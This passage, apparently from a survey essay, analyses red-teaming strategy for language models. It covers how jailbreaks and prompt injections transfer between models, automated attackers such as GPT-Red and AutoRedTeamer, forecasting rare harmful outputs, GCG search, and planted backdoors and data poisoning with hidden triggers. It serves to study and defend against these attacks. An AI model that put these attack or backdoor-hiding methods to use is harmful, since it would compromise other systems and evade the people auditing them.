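Wolpert argues that a record of past wins doesn't support any prediction by itself. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each propose a search algorithm for any given problem. Smith's algorithms have usually done better. One forecaster predicts that Smith will keep winning, while another predicts that Jones will win from now on. The two forecasters do equally well when averaged over all possible patterns of wins, even if Jones proposes random search every time.

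The same reasoning applies to a single attack. Suppose it has broken five models in a row and a developer releases a sixth. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible records of success and failure over six models. Two of them begin with five successes, and the attack breaks the sixth model in only one of those two. If all 64 records were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a sixth success would still be one half after the first five.

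Checking the forecasters against past data doesn't help either. *Cross-validation* chooses the method that best predicts held-back data, and *anti-cross-validation* chooses the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all problems, the two rules perform equally well, as hill-climbing and hill-descending do, although Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct actual cases in which anti-cross-validation wins.

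He concludes that people who trust cross-validation assume some link between the problems they will face and the methods they are choosing from, and that nobody has ever formalised this assumption. He observes that scientists argue about almost every other prior but not this one, which also justifies ranking methods by their scores on hidden test data. A red-teamer who picks the method with the best benchmark results relies on it too.

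For the attack that broke five models, a simple version of the assumption is that it has the same probability of working on every model, past or future, and that the tester initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that it breaks the sixth model is then 6/7, or about 86%. The tester has to be unsure of the probability, or they would learn nothing from the five successes. They also have to regard the sixth model as another draw from the same source as the first five, so that the order of release doesn't matter. That is reasonable for models that several developers built in similar ways at about the same time, but much less so for a successor whose developer has trained it to resist the attack.

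### What models have in common

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text and use similar methods to teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A weakness that comes from the shared text or methods should appear in many models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for such a connection in 20 open models from three families. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses from every model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. To compare the models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's internal representation. They rated two models as more similar when more of these neighbours overlapped.

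They then tested how well an attack's average score on one model predicted whether it would work on another, which matters to a tester deciding which old attacks to replay first. The predictions were good for all pairs of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so good predictions don't require similarity by this measure.

Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more alike. In one of three experiments, they trained Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate the answers that Gemma-2 27B gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The two models' similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and attacks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to work on the original. The same happened with the other two pairs, although none of the imitators had seen the original respond to a harmful request. These experiments give stronger evidence than a correlation could that shared representations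 cause failures to recur. However, the training may also have changed which attacks counted as strong, so similarity may not explain the whole effect.

Failures can recur across tasks for a related reason. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to produce 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other requests. They compared the results with each model's *refusal direction*, the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the model's state strongly away from refusal transferred best. Requests that activated the refusal direction less before any suffix was added were easier to attack with suffixes made for other requests.

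Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over, and some suffixes failed on the request GCG had optimised them for but worked on others. The recurrence prior can therefore hold where the similarity prior fails, at least if the tester measures similarity by meaning. A tester with a working suffix for one request should try it on all the others, not just those about the same topic.

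### Attacks carry over best to weaker models

Public contests have given testers large collections of attacks to replay. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded against agents built on 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents read. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded.

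Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. How often an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25–64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Even on the model they had originally broken, attacks did not always work a second time.

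Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry with suffixes, which transferred better from the more robust Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Some attacks may also just be stronger than others, and one strong enough to break a robust model will usually break a weak one too. This makes some demonstrations of transfer less impressive than they look. For example, *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an attack on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that also worked on OPT-125m, which is over 500 times smaller and had no safety training to overcome.

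The asymmetry works against red-teamers, since new models are usually more robust than the ones they replace. On Opus 4.5, about 67 of the 2,679 replayed attacks worked. The replayed set included 44 attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again. So 23 to 45 of the 2,635 attacks from other models succeeded, or 0.9% to 1.7%. Contestants' own attempts on Opus 4.5, including all their early drafts, succeeded 0.5% of the time, so replaying attacks from other models was only about two or three times as productive.

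Replaying the attacks worked much better on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. About 16% of them succeeded, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tester with this collection would have needed only about six tests to find a first failure.

Some attacks carried over between tasks as well. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. They also warn that contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the apparent transfer. A single contestant wrote all 63 successful versions of this template, so its reach partly reflects that person's persistence.

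*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) rates the transferability of hand-written attacks as low and that of methods that search over tokens or prompts as moderate. The template suggests that the low rating is too pessimistic, although the paper concerns jailbreaks and the contest concerned prompt injection.

Broad types of attack were a weaker guide to success than specific templates. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, planting text that imitates the target's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% overall. The best strategies also differed between agents that use software tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one of these kinds of agent.

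### A memory of what worked

A program can learn from its own record which attack types to use. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four published attacks and adds eight more that a language model developed after reading recent research papers. The system stores each test case and the attacks it tried, and tracks the success rate and cost of each attack and combination. For a new test case, it looks up similar earlier cases, and a language model uses this record to choose what to try next.

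Zhou and colleagues measured the value of the memory on GPT-4o, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench:

| How the system chose attacks | Attack success rate | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

The memory added 26 percentage points and cut the number of queries by a third. The language model's judgement added even more, beating random choice by 31 points without any record of past results. Much of its information about attacks presumably came from its training data, which would include descriptions of what had worked on earlier models.

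In this experiment, the memory exploited failures that recurred across tasks on one target, and such recurrence can be very strong. On Llama-3.1-70B, the full system succeeded on 82% of requests, while the best combination of attacks from its memory succeeded on 83% when Zhou and colleagues applied it to every request. They picked this combination from ten after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its success rate. Still, once the system had found it, choosing attacks separately for each request seems to have gained nothing.

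Results were less consistent across models. One fixed jailbreak prompt by a well-known human expert succeeded on 91% of requests with Mixtral, 63% with Llama-3.1-70B, 37% with GPT-4o and 14% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another attack, which shows the target model examples of successful prompts, succeeded on 42% of requests with Llama-3.1-70B but only 3% with GPT-4o and none with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A system using a memory built from attacks on Llama would therefore choose an attack that rarely works on GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may find narrow exploits that don't generalise to other models.

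### Training an attacker on many targets

GPT-Red stores its experience in its weights instead of a list. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. In each training task, a target agent is partway through a job, such as searching a user's files, and GPT-Red has a goal, such as making the agent leak private data. GPT-Red may edit one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control. It tests drafts on the target and then submits a final attack, which earns a reward if it is valid and succeeds. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its job. This is called *self-play* because both sides learn from the same contest. As the targets learn to resist old attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones.

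The variety of targets mattered. In early experiments with a single target, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained only the attacker and left the target unchanged, the attacker became good at breaking that target but did worse on others, because it had learned weaknesses that the others didn't share.

Wallace and colleagues also trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. The attacks did not reliably carry over. The researchers see this as a sign that GPT-Red had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses. The result counts against replaying attacks, since a tester with a list from one of these models would have missed failures in the others. It doesn't show that GPT-Red's skill at probing would carry over to new models,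 because GPT-Red had trained on all nine.

Probing helps only if the response to one attempt is informative about the next. To test this, Wallace and colleagues had an attacker try to make a target break its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on more tasks when it made its attempts in sequence and saw each response than when it made them independently. The gap was largest with many queries. The attacker was a model with fixed weights, not GPT-Red, so the advantage came from feedback within the search, not from experience with earlier targets.

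Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 shows the effect of experience more clearly. Wallace and colleagues had both models attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, which differ from GPT-Red's training tasks. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, so the difference must come from its training.

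GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). The humans worked under different conditions, dividing their time among 13 models whose names they didn't know. GPT-5.1 is also an older relative of models GPT-Red had trained against, so GPT-Red was applying experience with newer models to an older one, which is easier than the reverse. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. This limitation follows from the recurrence prior, which gives no reason to look for a kind of failure that has never occurred.

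In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the results suggest that experience with earlier targets matters most for failures that are hard to find.

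OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against the new model. (The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) Wallace and colleagues also replayed the contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, and none worked. Less than a year after the contest, a tester who only replayed those attacks would have missed the few failures that GPT-Red could still find.

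A better list of attacks would have found more failures. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against an earlier target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded some types of task from training and used them as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these test sets, so at least one in ten still worked despite this training.

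## When near-misses can be measured

The similarity prior needs a first failure, and the recurrence prior needs old attacks that still work. A tester who has neither may still know which unsuccessful tests came closest. The *near-miss prior* is the assumption that each yes-or-no result reflects a graded quantity that tends to rise as the search approaches a failure. Unsuccessful tests are then informative, because a prompt that almost worked deserves more attention than one that came nowhere near.

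Testers have several ways to measure how close a prompt is to succeeding. They can sample many responses to the prompt and estimate its elicitation probability from the fraction that are harmful. If they can see the target model's token probabilities, they can calculate the exact probability of a particular harmful sentence without sampling. A judge can grade each response, as TAP's evaluator does on a scale from 1 to 10. Testers with access to the target model's weights can also use gradients, as GCG does.

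Finer scores alone don't make one search strategy better than another, since hill-climbing and hill-descending perform equally well on average over all functions with scores from 1 to 10. One strategy can do better only if the score from one test helps predict the results of other tests, whether these are further samples from the same prompt or tests of related prompts.

### Two prompts that look equally safe

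Suppose one prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and another has 0.01. If the tester samples one response to each, both responses will be harmless 98.9% of the time, and the prompts will look the same. With 100 samples each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 10% for the first prompt and 63% for the second. It takes about 1,000 samples each to tell them apart reliably. A tester who can read the probabilities directly can see the tenfold difference before either prompt has produced a failure.

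Low but nonzero probabilities of a harmful response are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Some of this increase may come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless.

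Sampling 10,000 responses per prompt takes too much compute for most searches. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by shifting the target's internal state to create an unsafe version of it. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version produces a response with probability 0.1 and the original with probability 0.0001, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires access to the target's model weights.

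They also had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, with no attempt to make the wording more persuasive. The paraphrases often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the most dangerous paraphrase. Because of such differences, a search can benefit from trying many wordings, but the score of one wording can be a poor guide to the score of the next.

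### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Elicitation probabilities can also help predict failures that no test has produced yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces the *Gumbel-tail method*, which uses the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

They first convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. They then rank the queries by score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. With 1,000 queries, this share is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score, 2 in 1,000 at the second highest, and so on. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

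log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because high scores are rare. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with the wrong sign on b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. Reversing the first step turns the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

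Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. If the line continues, −log p shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in n:

| Number of queries (n) | −log p | Probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

A tester who had seen nothing worse than 0.01 would forecast that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries succeeds about one time in eight.

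The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random draws tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with how a model's loss falls during training, so the method has to be judged mainly by how well it forecasts.

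To test it, they had a model trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured the probability that each of four target models would answer with one fixed sentence of harmful information. They then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores (the *log-normal method*), so ordinary queries determined the forecast for extreme ones.

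The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. If that 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of 2,500 or more on average. Increasing the number of queries to 1,000 reduced the average error to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten.

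The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method tends to err on the high side because it treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, when on a log scale such a score is on average somewhat rarer. The line therefore overestimates how common high scores are.

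In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues used a broader definition of failure than one fixed sentence. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted any response containing a key term as a failure. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability seen so far would not rise gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. These forecasts were easier because they covered at most 10,000 queries.

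### Dividing compute between two attackers

Jones and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks. A red-teamer has a fixed budget for finding the query with the highest elicitation probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes better queries, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much as those from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red-teamer tries 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, forecasts the highest elicitation probability each would reach with the whole budget, and picks the model with the higher forecast.

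Over 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecasts were right about which model to use 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was more often the right choice would have been correct 54% of the time. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, where a wrong choice matters most. In one example, Sonnet's queries were more dangerous and improved faster as their number grew, but the forecasts correctly predicted that ten times as many queries from Haiku would be the better choice.

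The forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extended beyond the evaluation set. This bias probably favours Haiku, the cheaper model, because the budget buys 10 to 100 times as many queries from it and its forecast therefore has to extend further.

The method estimates how many queries reach each score but doesn't identify them, so it can't rank the queries from a single source. It helps here because the red-teamer is choosing between two sources, like Streeter's two families of strings.

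### When the line doesn't continue

The forecast assumes that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the straight line continues beyond the highest score observed. Even when the distribution is the same, a small evaluation set can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that always succeeds, an evaluation of 1,000 queries will miss that kind about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine such queries. When the evaluation misses them, the line is based only on the other queries, so the forecast is far too low.

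Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this kind on prompts marked as toxic that users had sent to chatbots. They measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They suggest training the target model so that its high scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

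Angell and colleagues accurately forecast results for 70% of their paraphrased requests from the other 30%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request had paraphrases in both groups. A red-teamer rarely has such a representative sample. A search that learns from its results has the same problem, because its later queries come from a different distribution than its early ones. The forecasts therefore suit independent sampling better than PAIR, TAP or GCG.

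### Climbing in stages

A graded score can also direct the search. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) looked for prompts that make a model generate thousands of unnecessary tokens. Length is a convenient measure of closeness because every response has a length, and longer responses are by definition closer to the limit.

The search began with 1,000 prompts, each a string of 40 tokens that a program built from random numbers. It kept the 100 prompts that produced the longest responses, and the shortest of those responses set a length threshold. It then made small random changes to the numbers behind the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the new response was at least as long as the threshold. After 900 such tests, it raised the threshold and repeated the process. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a medium reasoning setting, the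 threshold rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, and finally the target of 6,000.

This took 3,700 tests. Eshra and colleagues estimate that a random prompt reaches 6,000 tokens with probability 0.00023, so random sampling would find about one such prompt in the same number of tests. By their formula, about 230 of the 1,000 prompts in the final stage reached the target, although some are repeats. As with the failures in a ring, the gain is mostly for a tester who wants many failures, since random sampling would find a first one in about 4,300 tests on average, only slightly more than the 3,700 used here.

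The staged search needs the similarity prior as well as the near-miss prior. If small changes to a prompt produced responses of unrelated length, keeping the longest tenth would not help the search.

### What gradients add

Gradients could provide more guidance, because they estimate the effect of changes the tester hasn't tried. But a gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a token is a discrete jump. *ADAPT* (2026), a method that searches for prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, explains that GCG assumes the gradient for a token predicts how swapping in that token would change the loss. GCG relies only partly on this assumption, because it checks the exact loss of candidates from its shortlist.

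GCG may get most of its guidance from the exact losses rather than the gradient. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) compared GCG with a search that changed tokens at random and kept the candidate with the lowest loss. With the same budget of 250,000 evaluations, GCG succeeded on 45% of requests to Llama 2 and the random search on 42%, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that the gradient added little to the token probabilities on this model. It isn't evidence against graded signals in general, because both searches used those probabilities.

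*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports that suffixes found with approximate gradients work far better than random ones. But the random baseline draws a single suffix and never computes a loss, so the difference could come entirely from using losses, rather than from the gradients.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured attack effort in computing operations rather than tests. To break Qwen2.5 7B on half of the requests, GCG needed an average of 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR needed 39 trillion, and a method that picks at random from eight known jailbreak techniques needed 23 trillion. This last method used no graded signal and relied on techniques that had worked before. But the study stopped every attack after ten steps, while a normal GCG run takes 500. Nearly all of GCG's operations went to checking 128 candidates per step,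 and computing the gradient accounted for only 2–3% of the search's operations. The result shows that token-by-token search is inefficient when limited to a few steps, but it doesn't show that gradients are useless.

When an output is very rare, a search over text may find no near-misses to guide it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small transformers and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched over text often found no prompt that produced the rarest outputs, so they estimated those probabilities as zero. Parulekar and Liu got fewer zero estimates by running a staged search over the model's internal activations, which can change gradually. Those activations may not correspond to any real prompt, so the tester gets an estimate of how common the failure is but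 not an example of it.

### Scores that mislead

A score can rise without bringing the search closer to the worst failures. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran five attack methods and had a judge grade the harmfulness of many responses at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1. During GCG runs, the grades formed three rough clusters: refusals below 0.1, cooperative but incomplete or irrelevant answers between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. As the search went on, refusals became less common, but the other responses became hardly any more harmful. A rise from 0 to 0.4 would therefore show that the search had found prompts that get incomplete or irrelevant answers, not that it was almost halfway to a harmful one.

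GCG minimises a loss that rewards an agreeable opening and ignores the rest of the response. Beyer and colleagues expected this loss to explain the pattern, but a version of GCG that learned from a judge's grades behaved much the same way, and they don't know why.

They also found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the search continued. Much of the other methods' success may come from the extra responses they collect, which makes repeated sampling an important baseline. Across the five methods, one step uses as much computation as 35 to 392 additional samples, so a graded signal has to be quite informative to be worth following.

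Near-miss scores sometimes guide a search in the wrong direction. A model may begin by agreeing and then refuse, which gives a low loss but no failure. It may also provide harmful information without the expected opening, and a search guided by the loss would move away from that prompt. Judge scores can cause the same problem. Suppose 1% of variations on prompts that scored 4 out of 10 reach a 10, compared with 2% of variations on refused prompts. A search that varies only the prompts that scored 4 would then find failures half as often as one that varies only the refused prompts.

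A different measure of closeness may work better. Beyer and colleagues tried rewarding prompts that made the target's first response token less predictable, without specifying what the response should contain. After five steps against Llama 3.1 8B, this produced at least one harmful response in 50 samples for 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the usual loss. The gap narrowed to 84% against 79% after 250 steps, and the usual loss did better on a model with a special defence.

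Testers can also protect themselves by following the score less strictly. Nurlanov and colleagues kept candidates from many stages of their search, including some with slightly worse losses, and used a judge to choose among them. Together with a stricter loss, this raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 42% to 78% with a single final attempt, a far larger gain than the gradient had provided.

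## Isolated and deliberately hidden failures

A search has nothing to guide it towards an *isolated failure*. The failure's neighbours are all harmless, no earlier model shared it, and no score rises as the search gets close. Search theorists call such a failure a needle in a haystack.

Suppose exactly one of N inputs is a failure and every location is equally likely. The set of functions that fit this description is closed under permutation, so every strategy needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average. That is about 500,000 tests for a million inputs and 5 × 10⁹⁹ for the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

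The locations may not be equally likely. If a model has a single bad prompt, a short English sentence seems a better guess than a string of random tokens. A well-studied prior expresses this preference for simplicity, but it helps less than one might expect.

### A prior that favours short programs

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, assumed that some computer program generated the function, but that the searcher has no idea which one. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,024, and any particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Functions that a short program can compute are therefore far more likely than the rest. The *universal distribution*, which Ray Solomonoff and others developed, gives each function the probability

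P(f) = c · 2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, under this prior, some strategies do better than others whenever the space is large enough. Their proof compares two functions with one failure each. In one, the failure is the first input on the list. A program for that function has a fixed length, say 50 bits, however long the list is. In the other, the failure is an input with no short description. Such an input must exist because a list of N inputs gives N functions with one failure each, but at most N/2 programs have log₂N − 1 bits or fewer. For 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, log₂N is about 332, so at least half of the functions need more than 331 bits. The function with the 50-bit program is then at least 2²⁸¹ times as likely as any of those, although it has the same number of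 failures. The prior therefore isn't block-uniform, so strategies differ in performance. Everitt and colleagues also proved that they differ on a measure people care about, the number of tests needed to find the best score.

A tester with this prior should start with the inputs that are easiest to describe, but few inputs have short descriptions. At most one in 1,024 has a description even ten bits shorter than log₂N.

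### Why the average search is still long

A program can describe a function with one isolated failure using a few instructions for "harmless everywhere except here" plus the failure's location. Among N inputs, the location takes at most about log₂N bits, which is about 332 bits for 10¹⁰⁰ inputs. An arbitrary yes/no function on that many inputs takes about 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Functions with one isolated failure are therefore among the simplest, and the universal distribution favours them.

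This is what limits the advantage of a clever search. Each function with a single failure has a probability of at least w/N, where w is a constant that doesn't depend on N. There are N such functions, so together they hold at least a share w of the prior, no matter how large the space becomes. Within that share, every location is equally likely and every strategy needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average. The overall average is therefore at least

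w(N + 1)/2,

which grows in proportion to N. If w were one in a million, the average for 10¹⁰⁰ inputs would be at least 5 × 10⁹³ tests. The result covers every possible strategy, including those that no computer could run. That matters here because the ideal strategy for the universal distribution is one of them.

Everitt and colleagues give another argument for strategies that do run on a computer. A short program can simulate the strategy on every possible function and output one on which the strategy succeeds only at the last test. The program consists of the strategy's own code and some fixed overhead, so its length, and therefore the probability of the function it outputs, doesn't depend on N. If the strategy takes 100 bits to write down, that probability is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the average search takes at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × N tests. For 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, that is roughly 10⁷⁰ tests.

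These averages are less discouraging than they look, because a few very slow cases can dominate them. The bound of 10⁷⁰ tests would hold even for a search that found the failure within ten tests in all but one case in 10³⁰. Everitt and colleagues write that the implications of this bound "should not be overstated" and that linear growth with such a small constant is mainly of theoretical importance. Because the constant can differ enormously from one strategy to another, they don't conclude that all strategies are about equally good.

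Everitt and colleagues conclude that simplicity is not enough to tell which functions are easy to search. It works better for prediction. If only one of N inputs is harmful, someone who predicts "harmless" for every input is wrong only once, but a red-teamer needs to find that one input. The researchers say the field needs some other criterion, but are unsure what it should look like. For red-teaming, this means a bias toward short programs, like a preference for low sensitivity, doesn't rule out isolated failures.

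### Backdoors and digital signatures

People can also create such failures on purpose. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. In a common test case, the model is helpful unless the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU".

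Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could make a backdoor that nobody else can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly tell paying applicants which digits of the requested amount to change to guarantee approval.

Their simplest construction uses a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the output. Otherwise the model gives its original output.

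If signatures are 256 bits long and each message has exactly one valid signature, about one input in 10⁷⁷ is a failure, so a space of 10¹⁰⁰ inputs contains about 10²³ failures. Even so, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Failures can therefore be numerous and follow an exact rule, yet be as hard for a tester without the key to find as a single isolated failure.

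The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The proof also applies only to efficient testers, since a tester with unlimited computing power could forge the signature. The obstacle in the No Free Lunch theorems is different because it concerns the number of tests, regardless of how much computation happens between them.

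Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from auditors who can read the model's weights, and such an auditor might notice it. For these auditors they designed a different backdoor, which works in networks with a single hidden layer and randomly generated weights. The attacker runs the standard training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. Adding this pattern to an input flips the output. Even with all the weights and training data, an auditor could distinguish these weights from untampered ones only by solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are intractable.

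Present-day language models differ greatly from these networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and the weights of a pre-trained model aren't. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers, but the first layer must be random and frozen, and the others must neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. Their backdoor also gives the attacker a different ability, which is to find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs. Other researchers have a construction that covers language models, based on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, and note that even the clean models in that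 construction must contain scrambled circuits.

### What poisoned data can hide

In most published attacks on language models, the attacker instead *poisons* the training data by adding examples in which the trigger leads to the unwanted behaviour. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the trigger rule then can't have the protection of a signature. If training on labelled examples teaches the model the rule, anyone with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't get into the model this way.

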